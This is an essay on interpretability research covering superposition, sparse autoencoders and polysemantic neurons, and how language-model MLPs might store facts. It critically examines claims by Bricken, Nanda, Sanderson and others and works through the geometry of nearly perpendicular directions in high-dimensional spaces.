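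He believed that networks are hard to interpret largely because of superposition, and gave the example of a neuron that fires for "Chinese", "fish", "trees" and the full stops in web addresses. But if researchers use an SAE to project the activation vectors into a higher-dimensional space with a sparsity penalty, he said, "you get out very clean features". He compared this to undoing a compression. If the original data were high-dimensional and sparse, the SAE returns them to that form.

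This short account explains well what the tool is for, but it makes the result sound more like a discovery of sparsity than it is. An SAE produces a long, sparse list because its designers gave it many directions and penalised it for using them. It would do so even with activation vectors that had never held any compressed features. The resulting directions count as evidence only if they have clear meanings and the right effects on the output, as in the Arabic example, and Bricken knew this well. About an hour later, Patel asked Bricken what could convince him that features were the wrong way to think about models. Bricken said it would be a good criticism if the features merely clustered the data, or if turning up a feature for marriage had no corresponding effect on what the model wrote. He also thought some representations might be continuous surfaces on which every point means something,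 which would make labelling separate features much harder. His team had tried some experiments on images but hadn't looked very hard.

Patel had also asked Bricken what a feature is. Bricken first called it a direction in activation space, then a hidden variable with causal influence over the system. Finally he said "it's a feature if you call it a feature", which he said was tautological. The first two definitions differ because every direction in activation space meets the first, but most directions probably don't correspond to a variable that the model uses.

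He then brought up a problem that the toy model doesn't have. An SAE finds as many features as it has capacity for, so a small one may learn a single direction for birds, while a larger one learns separate directions for ravens, eagles and sparrows. Patel objected that if "bird", "love", "deception" and a complicated proof held in mind are all features, the word covers almost anything. Bricken replied that they are all discrete units that get their meaning from their connections to other units, and he thought that was specific enough to be useful. His definition doesn't determine whether the bird or the raven is the real unit, so it can't be used to count a model's features.

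### Neel Nanda's whirlwind tour

Nanda, who by then led a team at Google DeepMind, gave nearly the same explanation that July in *Mechanistic Interpretability: A Whirlwind Tour* (2024), a short talk at an AI safety workshop. He said researchers had hoped that neurons would correspond to concepts, but then found neurons such as one that fires for poetry, card games and poker. He presented superposition as the explanation and SAEs as the tool for resolving it.

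Nanda said how sure he was more often than Bricken had. Bricken had told Patel it was "almost given" that a lot of things are encoded in superposition, while Nanda called this the "current best guess". He said the underlying idea, that models represent features linearly, had a fair amount of evidence but no proof. He was optimistic about SAEs, and cited the version of Claude that claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic turned up its feature for the bridge. He also wanted better ways to evaluate SAEs, and wanted people to try to break them before the field invested too much in them. Asked which accepted idea was most likely to turn out false, he said it was extremely plausible that the linear picture is only partly true, though he hadn't seen evidence of anything important outside it.

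Nanda explained the SAE using the idea of a dictionary of concepts. A model represents many concepts, each with its own direction, and on any input nearly all of them have a score of zero. The vector for "king", for example, is roughly the direction for male plus the direction for royalty. The SAE learns both the dictionary and the scores.

The "king" example is easy to follow, but it shows features adding up, and two features in a space of thousands of dimensions don't need superposition. An SAE also might not return the dictionary Nanda described for this example. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, each of length 1, and both are active at strength 1. Using both gives a penalty of 2λ. Using a single direction reserved for "king" gives a penalty of only about 1.41λ, because the sum of the two has length √2. If kings come up often enough and the SAE has an unused direction, training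 will tend to give "king" its own entry. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a general theory of this kind of mixing and traces it to features that frequently occur together.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Both men described neurons that respond to unrelated things and quickly gave superposition as the reason. Written introductions do this too. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, first considers whether a neuron that fires for cats and cars might be detecting something they share, such as sleekness. A sleekness detector should also fire for snakes and ferrets, but the neurons tested in experiments did not. The explainer then says that polysemantic neurons "seem to result from" superposition.

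On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz reasoned in the other direction. He argued that Llama 3's smallest version has to reuse the 4,096 numbers it passes per token between layers, because the world has far more concepts than that, and McGrath agreed. This is a decent argument for expecting superposition, and if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be mixed. But it doesn't follow that a mixed neuron is a sign of more features than neurons.

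The research papers were more careful than the conversations about them. Bricken and colleagues call superposition one potential cause of mixed neurons. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, who developed the same tool independently, call it "one hypothesised cause" in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

*Towards Monosemanticity* contains a counterexample. Before settling on SAEs, the Anthropic team tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but individual neurons still responded to more than one feature. The paper explains this with a hypothetical model that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together. Each feature is followed by a different token.

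If the neuron fires only for A, the model is always right about A. On the other three quarters of inputs it has to spread its guess over three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss, but nothing is in superposition, because the model has only grouped A and B and can't tell them apart.

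Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who had also worked as a grant-maker, kept meeting people who treated mixed neurons and superposition as the same thing, and thought the confusion had cost him many hours. In April 2024 he wrote *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* in about twelve hours. He accepted that mixed neurons are common. When researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203, under 2%. But he argued that neurons can become mixed in several ways, and that superposition is only one of them.

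One is for the features to be perpendicular, with room for all of them, but at an angle to the neurons, like the rotated pair in the French music example. Since the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, one might expect training to line features up with neurons. Chan gives reasons why it might not, and the neatest is a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. It can use the identity

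xy = ¼ [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. He trained a network of four neurons that did roughly this. A neuron that reads x + y responds when x is large and also when y is large, so it looks mixed, but there are only two features and four neurons. One could also say that x + y was the natural feature all along, and that the researcher had been looking for the wrong thing.

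A model might also represent some features nonlinearly. Chan points to a result from the Polytope Lens paper, in which multiplying one layer's activations by a constant could change an image classifier's answer from "cougar" to "fire screen". If only the direction of the activation vector carried meaning, scaling the vector should not have changed the answer. A network might even memorise its data in something like a binary code, with no meaningful features at all, though he doubts that ordinary training would produce this.

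Training can also mix neurons by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Because a network starts with random weights, some neurons respond slightly to two features at once, and training can strengthen both responses instead of separating them. The researchers traced this to regularisation, which is pressure during training towards small or sparse values, and to noise in the neurons. When the two features never appear together, sharing a neuron may add no error, as in the zero-error rows of the two-feature table, and there is then little pressure during training to separate them. Shi and colleagues note that the evidence comes mainly from simplified settings, although Lecomte and colleagues also saw the effect in trained models.

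In a footnote to the post, Chan describes a similar result from his own small experiments. He trained networks on tasks such as taking absolute values, and made them wide enough to reach zero error. They still tended to learn solutions with mixed neurons, even though a clean solution existed.

Chan adds that accidental mixing is more likely to survive when features are sparse, because a network is rarely penalised for confusing two features that rarely occur together. This makes the mixed neurons in InceptionV1's later layers weaker evidence for the toy model, since accidental mixing would also increase as features get rarer.

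### Telling the causes apart

The causes make different predictions, at least in principle.

| Why the neuron looks mixed | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Superposition | More features than dimensions, in directions that aren't all perpendicular, and a stated method that recovers them |
| Rotated features | A rotation of the axes that gives every feature an axis to itself |
| Accident of training | Mixing that persists when neurons outnumber features, with different pairings after a new random start |
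| Grouping to lower the loss | No way to tell from the activation vector which of the grouped features is present |
| An unfamiliar concept | A single description that fits everything the neuron responds to |

In Chan's rotation test, some rotation will separate the features if they are perpendicular and there are no more of them than dimensions, but no rotation can if there are more features than dimensions. The standard for superposition in the first row comes from Shi and colleagues, who point out that a collection of neuron labels can't meet it because labels don't show how many features there are or how their directions are arranged.

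The last row comes from a commenter on Chan's post, who imagined a researcher with little knowledge of thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction responds both to heat and to two gases mixing, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it represents several unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds a simpler source of confusion in language models, where some apparent superposition comes from neurons that respond to a single word with several meanings. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and money may only be responding to the word itself.

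These tests are hard to run in a real model without a list of its features. Chan conceded that he had no demonstration of mixed neurons without superposition in a real model, and wasn't sure what such a demonstration would look like. He still thought superposition probably causes a substantial share of the mixing.

SAEs come closer than mixed neurons to testing whether a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The 4,096 directions that Bricken and colleagues studied can't all be perpendicular in a space of 512 dimensions, so the test is whether they represent more than 512 separate features. The Arabic script direction has a specific effect on the output, which is good evidence that at least some of the directions represent real features. But several other directions in the same SAE also respond to Arabic script, and one of them is active on the prefix "al-", where the main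 one is not. Counting directions therefore overstates the number of features by some unknown amount, and, as Bricken told Patel, a bigger SAE would have split them further.

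## The 3Blue1Brown example of a stored fact, August 2024

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, approached superposition by asking how a language model knows which sport Michael Jordan played. He published his answer, *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson, 2024), on 31 August as chapter 7 of a series on deep learning. It follows a chapter on attention and explains the MLP block, using figures from OpenAI's GPT-3, where such blocks hold about two thirds of the parameters.

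Sanderson expected viewers to have watched the previous two chapters or to know roughly what a transformer is, but not to know any interpretability research. In the video *How might LLMs store facts*, he first mentions superposition almost 18 minutes in, after the main example.

He also mentions there that a conversation with Neel Nanda inspired the layout. Eight months earlier, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had studied how a language model recalls which sports athletes play. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) describes the work in five posts for other researchers, and the first post now includes a welcome for readers who arrive from 3Blue1Brown.

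### A neuron that works as an AND gate

Sanderson supposes that the model has a direction M for the first name Michael, a direction J for the surname Jordan and a direction B for basketball, all nearly perpendicular. If an activation vector E encodes the first name Michael, its dot product with M is 1, and otherwise it is zero or negative. J works the same way for the surname. Since the name takes two tokens, he also supposes that an earlier attention layer has passed "Michael" to the vector for "Jordan", so that vector encodes both.

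The MLP block first multiplies E by a matrix, which means taking the dot product of E with each of the matrix's rows. Suppose that the first row is M + J, and that the block then adds an offset, or bias, of −1. The first neuron is

a = ReLU((M + J) · E − 1) = ReLU(M · E + J · E − 1)

| Name in the text | M · E | J · E | Sum with bias | Neuron a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
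| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither name | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron is active only if both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present, so it works as an AND gate. Without the bias and the ReLU, it would respond half as strongly to Michael Phelps, a swimmer, as to Michael Jordan.

The block then multiplies its neurons by a second matrix, which has one column for each neuron. If the first column is B, the block adds aB to the vector. The vector for the full name becomes E + B, which also encodes basketball, while this neuron adds nothing to the vectors for the other names. Sanderson points out that the column could also include other things the model associates with Jordan, such as the Chicago Bulls or the number 23.

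### How much the example assumes

Sanderson states most of his assumptions openly. For instance, he tells viewers to ignore what a dot product above 1 would mean. The AND gate depends on dot products not exceeding 1. If a passage about Michael Phelps gave M · E = 2, the neuron would activate with a value of 1, and the model would wrongly associate Phelps, a swimmer, with basketball.

The readouts also can't be exactly 0 or 1 if the directions are only nearly perpendicular. Suppose M, J and a direction P for Phelps all have length 1 and are 85 degrees apart, giving each pair a dot product of 0.087. The vector M + P then gives 1.087 for Michael and 0.174 for Jordan. After the bias, 0.26 is left, so about a quarter of a unit of basketball is added for Phelps. A bias of −1 leaves no margin for this error, because a single matching name already brings the sum to zero. A bias of −1.5 would put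 the threshold halfway between one matching name and two, and the model could double the column to make up for the weaker signal.

In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out how many dimensions such gates need when the directions are random. Their model stores m features, with k active at a time. Each pair of features has its own unit, which reads the sum of the two directions, as Sanderson's row does, and compares it with a threshold. If log k is small compared with log m, all the gates become reliable at about 8k log m dimensions with the threshold at 1.5, and at about 2k log m with the best threshold. The factors rise to 16 and 4 under a stricter standard that requires the average number of errors to go to zero, because a rare unlucky draw can produce many errors at once.

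For a million features with 30 active at once, the fuller versions of these formulas give roughly 5,100 to 8,300 dimensions, fewer than the 12,288 in GPT-3's vectors. With 100 active, they give more than 20,000. These figures are rough because the formulas are limits for very large numbers, but they suggest that Sanderson's clean readouts are a fair simplification when few features are active at once.

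They don't help with his other assumption, that each fact has its own neuron. Li and colleagues count only the width of the vector that the gates read. They give every pair of features its own unit, so a million features would need about 500 billion units.

After the example, Sanderson withdraws its assumption that a single neuron represents Michael Jordan. He says the rows do act as directions and the columns are what active neurons add, but that evidence suggests "individual neurons very rarely represent a single clean feature." He then introduces superposition as a hypothesis that might explain why. The example gives viewers a complete mechanism for the unrealistic single-neuron case. He doesn't return to the AND gate to show how it would work if many neurons shared the fact, so viewers get only a general idea of the realistic case.

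### What happened with real athletes

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wanted to find the mechanism that real models use. They studied facts because a model benefits from knowing as many as it can, which should push it to compress them. They gave names from Wikidata to Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and kept 1,500 athletes for whom it put more than 50% probability on the right sport, out of baseball, basketball and American football.

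They then simplified the model as far as they could without losing the answers. Attention in the first two layers combines the parts of the name at its last token. The MLP blocks of the next five layers look up the athlete, and attention heads in later layers extract the sport. When the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 on with a simple linear readout, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They could also remove the text before the name and all attention after the first two layers, and still read the right sport from the output of the five MLP blocks for 85% of athletes.

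These results support two of Sanderson's assumptions. Attention brings information about the first name to the surname, and the sport ends up in a form that a dot product can extract.

The AND gate, which comes from the same posts, did less well. The researchers wrote it as ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1). A single neuron per athlete would involve no superposition, so they tested a slightly more complicated version in which several neurons independently act as AND gates on the tokens of a name, and each adds all the facts the model stores about that athlete.

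If so, the five MLP blocks should be able to work in parallel. But when Google DeepMind's researchers cut the connections between blocks by replacing the signals with their averages, performance dropped significantly, because later blocks were using something that earlier ones had computed.

The researchers also collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and disabled neurons one at a time. If a neuron's column contained basketball, the Bulls and the number 23, disabling that neuron should have damaged all three facts. But how much a neuron mattered for one fact barely predicted how much it mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between neurons' importance for the year Jordan entered the NBA and for the year of an Olympics, perhaps just because both are years.

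Another test measured how much of an AND each neuron computes itself. The researchers took a neuron's average response to Michael Jordan, subtracted its responses to other Michaels and other Jordans, and added its response to names with neither part. A neuron that only adds up contributions from the two names scores 0, and a perfect AND gate scores 1. Sanderson's neuron scores 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0 before the ReLU and 1 after it, so its ReLU computes the entire AND. In the Pythia neurons that acted most directly on the sport, the nonlinearity typically accounted for only about 23% of the score, because earlier blocks had already computed most of the AND.

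### Two basketball players and one neuron

The team's alternative started from a problem with sharing neurons. Before the nonlinearity, a neuron that reads the two names separately just adds up their contributions. If f is that sum, including the bias, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If the neuron is active for both real basketball players, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The neuron therefore also fires for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Sanderson's neuron avoids this only because it has to detect just one person.

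A model could avoid the problem by first scrambling each full name into a vector nearly perpendicular to the vectors of all other names, even names that share a part with it. Later blocks could then look up the scrambled name, and one neuron could respond to many basketball players without responding to mixtures of their names. The researchers called this "hash and lookup", after the hash functions that programs use to scramble data.

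The pure form of this idea was also wrong. Scrambling should hide the sport until the lookup, but a linear readout got steadily better at finding it across the layers that supposedly did the scrambling. The blocks also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which a pure scrambler could not tell apart. But the outputs of most blocks had lost 60% to 70% of the additive structure in the equation above. The researchers thought the idea might be partly true, and found that version very hard to disprove.

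They did find one neuron that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its value with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron represented a category rather than one person, and on Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

The team judged that it had "mostly failed" to work out how the five blocks look up the facts. In hindsight, it didn't find this very surprising. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model remember that George Brett plays baseball, so the facts offer little structure for training to exploit, and there is no particular reason to expect a readable mechanism. The team recommended treating the early blocks as a lookup table and studying what later layers do with the results.

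Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged a weakness in the test case. They studied 1,500 facts in five blocks with about 10,000 neurons each, so these facts alone wouldn't force the model to use the same neuron for several facts. Any need to do so must come from everything else stored in Pythia.

### More AND gates than neurons

GPT-3 has just under 50,000 neurons in each of its 96 MLP blocks, or about 4.7 million in total. Nanda's team guessed that a model of its size stores more facts than that. The model also can't attach every relevant fact to the token "Michael" and sort them out later, because the vector would have to carry too many features at once. It has to use the combination of names to select the right facts, so it needs more AND gates than it has neurons. Nanda would call this computational superposition.

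*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that a layer can do this. Its task, the universal AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of m on-or-off features when only a few are on at a time. Sanderson's method would need one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

In this construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are on. To check whether Michael and Jordan are both present, one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

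Suppose there are ten such neurons. If only Michael and Jordan are on, all ten have the value 1, so their average is 1. If Michael and Phelps are on, only those of the ten that also read Phelps become active. If one does, the average is 0.1, which is close enough to zero to tell the cases apart. Every further active feature adds some interference, so the method relies on sparsity. It also relies on the subsets being small enough that the ten neurons seldom read a third feature.

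Each neuron now takes part in many AND gates, and no single neuron stands for Michael Jordan. Sanderson could have used this picture to finish his example.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights does the same job, given suitable readouts. This fits the DeepMind team's remark that an untrained MLP block should be fairly good at scrambling names. It also means that probes can mislead, because a probe could find "Michael and Jordan" in a layer that never learned anything about Michael Jordan. Nanda similarly worried that a probe might find "social Johnson".

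It is less clear that training finds this solution. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network on a version of the universal AND and found that the network learned dense circuits rather than a neat arrangement of small subsets.

### Why choosing the facts costs more

A model that stores facts doesn't need the AND of every pair of features. It needs to combine first and last names for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but not for Michael Duncan. In the universal AND construction, the neurons do the same thing whichever pairs matter. The readouts select the pairs, and they aren't included in the neuron count.

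Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, included the choice. They asked how large a network must be if it has to compute any given list of m′ ANDs, with both its inputs and its outputs in superposition. Their lower bound comes from counting. If there are m input features, each AND on the list is one of about m²/2 pairs, so there are roughly (m²/2) to the power m′ possible lists. Each list needs different parameters, and B bits can describe only 2 to the power B networks. Therefore

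B ≥ m′ log₂(m²/2), approximately

A layer of n neurons that reads from n others has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). Adler and Shavit proved that a bound of this form still holds if the network may make some mistakes, and constructed a network that comes close to it.

The table leaves out constant factors, and "up to logs" means that it also leaves out powers of log m. Here, s is the largest number of features on at once.

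| Task | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Store which of m′ features are on, without computing anything | log m′ is enough |
| All pairwise ANDs of m features, each with its own input (Hänni and colleagues) | A power of log m is enough |
| The same, with the m inputs in superposition | √m is enough, up to logs |
| A sparse circuit with m gates per layer and many layers | m^(2/3) s² is enough, up to logs |
| Any chosen list of m′ ANDs, with inputs and outputs in superposition (Adler and Shavit) | At least √(m′ log m′); √m′ log m′ is enough |

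Hänni and colleagues' theorem gives √m for the universal AND with inputs in superposition, although their abstract gives the weaker figure of m^(2/3). The m^(2/3) in the row for many layers comes from having to clean up interference between layers before it builds up. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Hänni and colleagues can use n neurons to simulate a circuit about n^1.5 wide, while Adler and Shavit get close to n² by applying a threshold after each stage.

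The logarithms matter a lot at realistic sizes. The proof for a power of log m uses the eighth power. For a million features, log₂ m is about 20, and its eighth power is about 25 billion. One neuron per pair would take 500 billion, so the construction uses about twenty times fewer neurons, ignoring constant factors. That is a much smaller reduction than one might expect from "a power of log m". The limits Hänni and colleagues list for their work include its reliance on very large sizes and on features that are only on or off.

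Sanderson ends his lesson by arguing that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension, so GPT-3's MLP block might be probing for orders of magnitude more features than its 50,000 neurons. But the exponential growth applies to storing features. Adler and Shavit show that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, so doubling the neurons raises that limit roughly fourfold.

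Sanderson's "orders of magnitude" may well still be right. One GPT-3 block has about 1.2 billion parameters. Suppose that each parameter holds two usable bits and that each fact is an AND of two names from a list of 100,000. Specifying each AND then takes about 32 bits, so the block can hold at most about 75 million of them, or about 1,500 per neuron. This upper limit leaves no room to record what each person is known for.

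Storing a fact about a person takes fewer bits if the model has already recognised the person. Each person needs only enough bits to pick out one answer, so 1,500 athletes and three sports take at least 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) gives a method for constructing MLP weights whose parameter count grows at the same rate as this minimum, provided the vectors for the answers are reasonably well spread out.

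In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that language models also store facts at the best possible rate, and that earlier explanations of fact storage don't account for this rate. Their method for constructing MLPs works inside a transformer and needs 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than previous methods to store the same number of facts. They demonstrated it by editing a transformer's facts, replacing its whole MLP with a newly constructed one.

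## The claim that nearly perpendicular directions grow exponentially

At the end of his lesson, Sanderson says that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This growth depends on how far from perpendicular the directions may be, and he suggests allowing angles between 89 and 91 degrees. In two or three dimensions, this range leaves room for hardly any extra directions. He attributes the growth in high dimensions to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma.

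He concludes that a space with ten times as many dimensions can hold far more than ten times as many ideas, and adds that this "might partially explain why model performance seems to scale so well with size."

The number of nearly perpendicular directions does grow exponentially with dimension, but at 89 degrees the growth only starts to matter in spaces with far more dimensions than the one he used to demonstrate it.

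### Ten thousand vectors in 100 dimensions

Sanderson's program starts with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions. The angles between pairs already cluster around 90 degrees. The program then adjusts the vectors over many steps to make them more perpendicular. Sanderson zooms in on the final plot to show that all the angles lie between 89 and 91 degrees.

In a correction on the lesson's page, Sanderson explains that a few pairs had in fact ended up with dot products near 1 or −1, so they were almost parallel or almost opposite. These pairs were at the far ends of the plot, and his cost function barely penalized them. He adds that he doesn't think 100,000 vectors can fit in 100 dimensions at this tolerance, though the demonstration had only 10,000. The written lesson also uses a wider range, 85 to 95 degrees, when it introduces the idea.

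*Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, a viewer's notes on the video, includes a script with the same set-up that shows how this can happen. The script takes the absolute value of each pair's dot product, subtracts 0.01, and adds up whatever is left above zero. A random pair adds about 0.07 on average, and a parallel pair adds 0.99. If the vectors lie along 100 perpendicular axes, with 100 vectors on each, every vector is parallel to 99 others and perpendicular to the remaining 9,900, and the average falls to about 0.01 per pair. The program can therefore reach a much lower total by making about 1% of the pairs parallel.

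The demonstration would have failed even with a better cost function. To see why, let e be the largest overlap allowed between two vectors of length 1, where overlap is the absolute value of their dot product. For angles between 89 and 91 degrees, e is cos 89°, or about 0.0175. For angles between 85 and 95 degrees, it is about 0.087.

Take any N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Square the dot product of every vector with every vector, including itself, and average the N² results. If the vectors are spread evenly over all directions, the average is exactly 1/d, and any unevenness raises it. Each vector's product with itself is 1, and the other squares are at most e², so

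N + N(N − 1)e² ≥ N²/d

When d e² is below 1, this rearranges to a limit that mathematicians call the Welch bound:

N ≤ d(1 − e²) / (1 − d e²)

With 100 dimensions and a limit of 89 degrees, N is at most 103, so allowing one degree of slack on either side of perpendicular makes room for at most three extra vectors. Among 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.0995, so the angle between them is about 84.3 degrees or less. The wider range in the written lesson is also too narrow for 10,000 vectors.

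The same inequality shows that "a few pairs" was an understatement. The 10,000 vectors form about 50 million pairs, and at least about 480,000 of them (nearly 1%) must lie outside the range of 89 to 91 degrees, because the pairs inside that range contribute too little to reach the required total.

### What the lemma guarantees

William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published their lemma about distances between points in 1984. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives a common version, which starts with N points in a space of any dimension and a distortion δ between 0 and 1. If d is greater than 8 ln N / δ², there is a linear map that takes the points into d dimensions and multiplies the squared distance between any two of them by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Other textbooks and lecture notes have 16, 20 or 200 instead of 8.

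To show that this result also applies to directions, we can start with N perpendicular arrows of length 1 in N dimensions and apply the map to their tips and the origin. The map hardly changes the arrows' lengths or the distances between their tips, so the angles between them can't change much either, and the arrows stay nearly perpendicular in the smaller space. Since the required d grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d, as Sanderson says.

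But the lemma guarantees very little at the sizes of real models. Luisto applied it to 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, and allowed overlaps of up to about a third. It guaranteed only 13 directions, whereas the axes alone provide 768 that are exactly perpendicular. For overlaps of up to 0.1, he calculates that a space needs nearly 30,000 dimensions before the lemma guarantees more directions than the axes do, and GPT-3 has 12,288. The lemma is weak here because it has to work for any set of points, and perpendicular directions are an easy special case.

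### Random directions

A more direct argument uses random directions. Jeff Edmonds of York University, who describes himself as "a math and not a machine learning guy", got excited about superposition after watching 3Blue1Brown and wrote up his own calculations in *Random Superposition* (2024). He draws every entry of every vector from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so each vector has a length close to 1.

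The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d small terms that mostly cancel, because each is as likely to be negative as positive. Its standard deviation is 1/√d, or about 0.009 in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, so a typical pair is within about half a degree of perpendicular without any adjustment.

The limit comes from the rare pairs that overlap much more. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than e is roughly exp(−d e²/2), and there are about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is

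(N²/2) · exp(−d e²/2)

This equals one half when

N = exp(d e²/4)

so at that size there is at least an even chance that no pair goes over. In 12,288 dimensions, the formula gives about 14 billion directions at 85 degrees but fewer than 3 at 89. Going from 85 to 89 degrees divides e by five, which divides the exponent by 25 because e is squared.

The square on the tolerance is easy to leave out. *I want to give you headache*, a learner's blog post, says the number of directions grows as the exponential of the tolerance times the dimension, and concludes that GPT-2's 768 dimensions can store 662,000 ideas. That figure is exp(0.01745 × 768), where 0.01745 is the unsquared tolerance for 89 degrees. The Welch bound allows at most 1,002 directions at that tolerance in 768 dimensions.

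Fewer than 3 directions at 89 degrees can't be the true limit either, since GPT-3's space has 12,288 perpendicular axes. Luisto gives an example of directions that can be added to the axes. In 768 dimensions, a vector whose entries are all the same size, with signs that are either all positive or alternating, overlaps each axis by less than 0.04. In 12,288 dimensions, one can choose the signs to make 12,288 more directions that are perpendicular to each other and overlap each axis by only 0.009. At least 24,576 directions therefore fit with every pair between 89 and 91 degrees apart, but this is only twice the number of axes, which is far from exponential growth.

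Choosing directions one at a time guarantees more of them than drawing them all at once. Each new direction rules out every direction that overlaps it by more than e. If it rules out a fraction p of all directions, at least 1/p can be chosen before none are left. At 85 degrees in GPT-3's space, p is about 4 × 10⁻²², so more than 10²¹ directions fit. The table compares the methods for 12,288 dimensions. Each figure is the number of directions a method guarantees, and the true maximum may be much higher.

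| Method | 85 to 95 degrees | 89 to 91 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Axes only | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, with constant 8 | 13 | 0 |
| Random directions, drawn all at once | About 14 billion | Fewer than 3 |
| Directions chosen one at a time | More than 10²¹ | 19 |

### Nick Yoder's estimates

The correction lists estimates that a viewer, Nick Yoder, sent to Sanderson. At 89 degrees, Yoder found that "things don't get interesting" until a space has more than 250,000 dimensions. At 85 degrees, he estimated that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions hold well over 40 billion vectors, and probably more than 10¹⁷. For 116,000 dimensions, which he considered possible for newer models, he estimated well over 10¹⁰⁰ vectors, and probably more than 10¹⁶⁰.

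Yoder also wrote an article about these calculations. In lawrenceyan's Hacker News discussion of it, *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*, a commenter called cgadski objected to the method. The article relies on a constant, C, measured in experiments, but the horizontal axis of one of its graphs is unclear. Depending on how the axis is read, the value of C that Yoder used for very large spaces came from either 30,000 vectors in two dimensions or two vectors in 30,000 dimensions. In the second case, he extended it to about 10²⁰⁰ vectors in some 12,000 dimensions. Neither is a sound basis for the result. The commenter also pointed out that mathematicians already study this problem as spherical codes, which the article never mentions.

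The objection is fair, but it doesn't overturn the estimates for 85 degrees. Choosing directions one at a time guarantees more than 10²¹ of them in 12,288 dimensions and more than 10¹⁹³ in 116,000, so Yoder's figures were too low if anything. His threshold for 89 degrees looks too pessimistic, because the same method guarantees more directions than dimensions starting at a little over 60,000 dimensions, though that is still about five times the width of GPT-3.

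The same commenter offered a way to make the exponential growth less surprising. Suppose someone sends a message as d numbers over a noisy line. The information that gets through is proportional to d, which is enough to pick out one message from a list whose length grows exponentially with d. The list can be made of nearly perpendicular vectors, sent one at a time, because the receiver can still tell them apart after some noise.

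### Reading features when many are active

Sanderson's argument is about how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space. But a model has to represent several features at once, and it also has to distinguish which of them are present in a given activation vector. Sanderson's segment never mentions sparsity, even though the toy model uses superposition only when features are sparse.

Suppose k features are active at strength 1, with random directions, and the model checks for another feature by taking the dot product of its activations with that feature's direction. Each active feature adds interference with a random sign and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the total has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). In GPT-3's space, this noise is 0.09 with 100 active features and 0.49 with 3,000, compared with a signal of 1 when the feature being checked is active.

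The table shows how often an absent feature would read above one half, and so look present, in 12,288 dimensions.

| Active features | Noise | False detections among a million features | Among 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | Almost none | About 200 |
| 300 | 0.16 | About 700 | About 9 million |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | About 40,000 | About 500 million |
| 3,000 | 0.49 | About 160,000 | About 2 billion |

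So 14 billion directions may fit in the space at 85 degrees, but with 100 of them active, this readout wrongly marks about 200 inactive ones as active. With 3,000 active, it is useless even if there are only a million features. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had fewer than 300 active directions per token on average, in a model of unknown width. Real features also vary in strength, and a model can learn better readouts than this one, so the table is only a rough guide.

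To keep false detections rare, the model needs roughly d = 8k ln N dimensions for N features, or equivalently

N = exp(d/8k)

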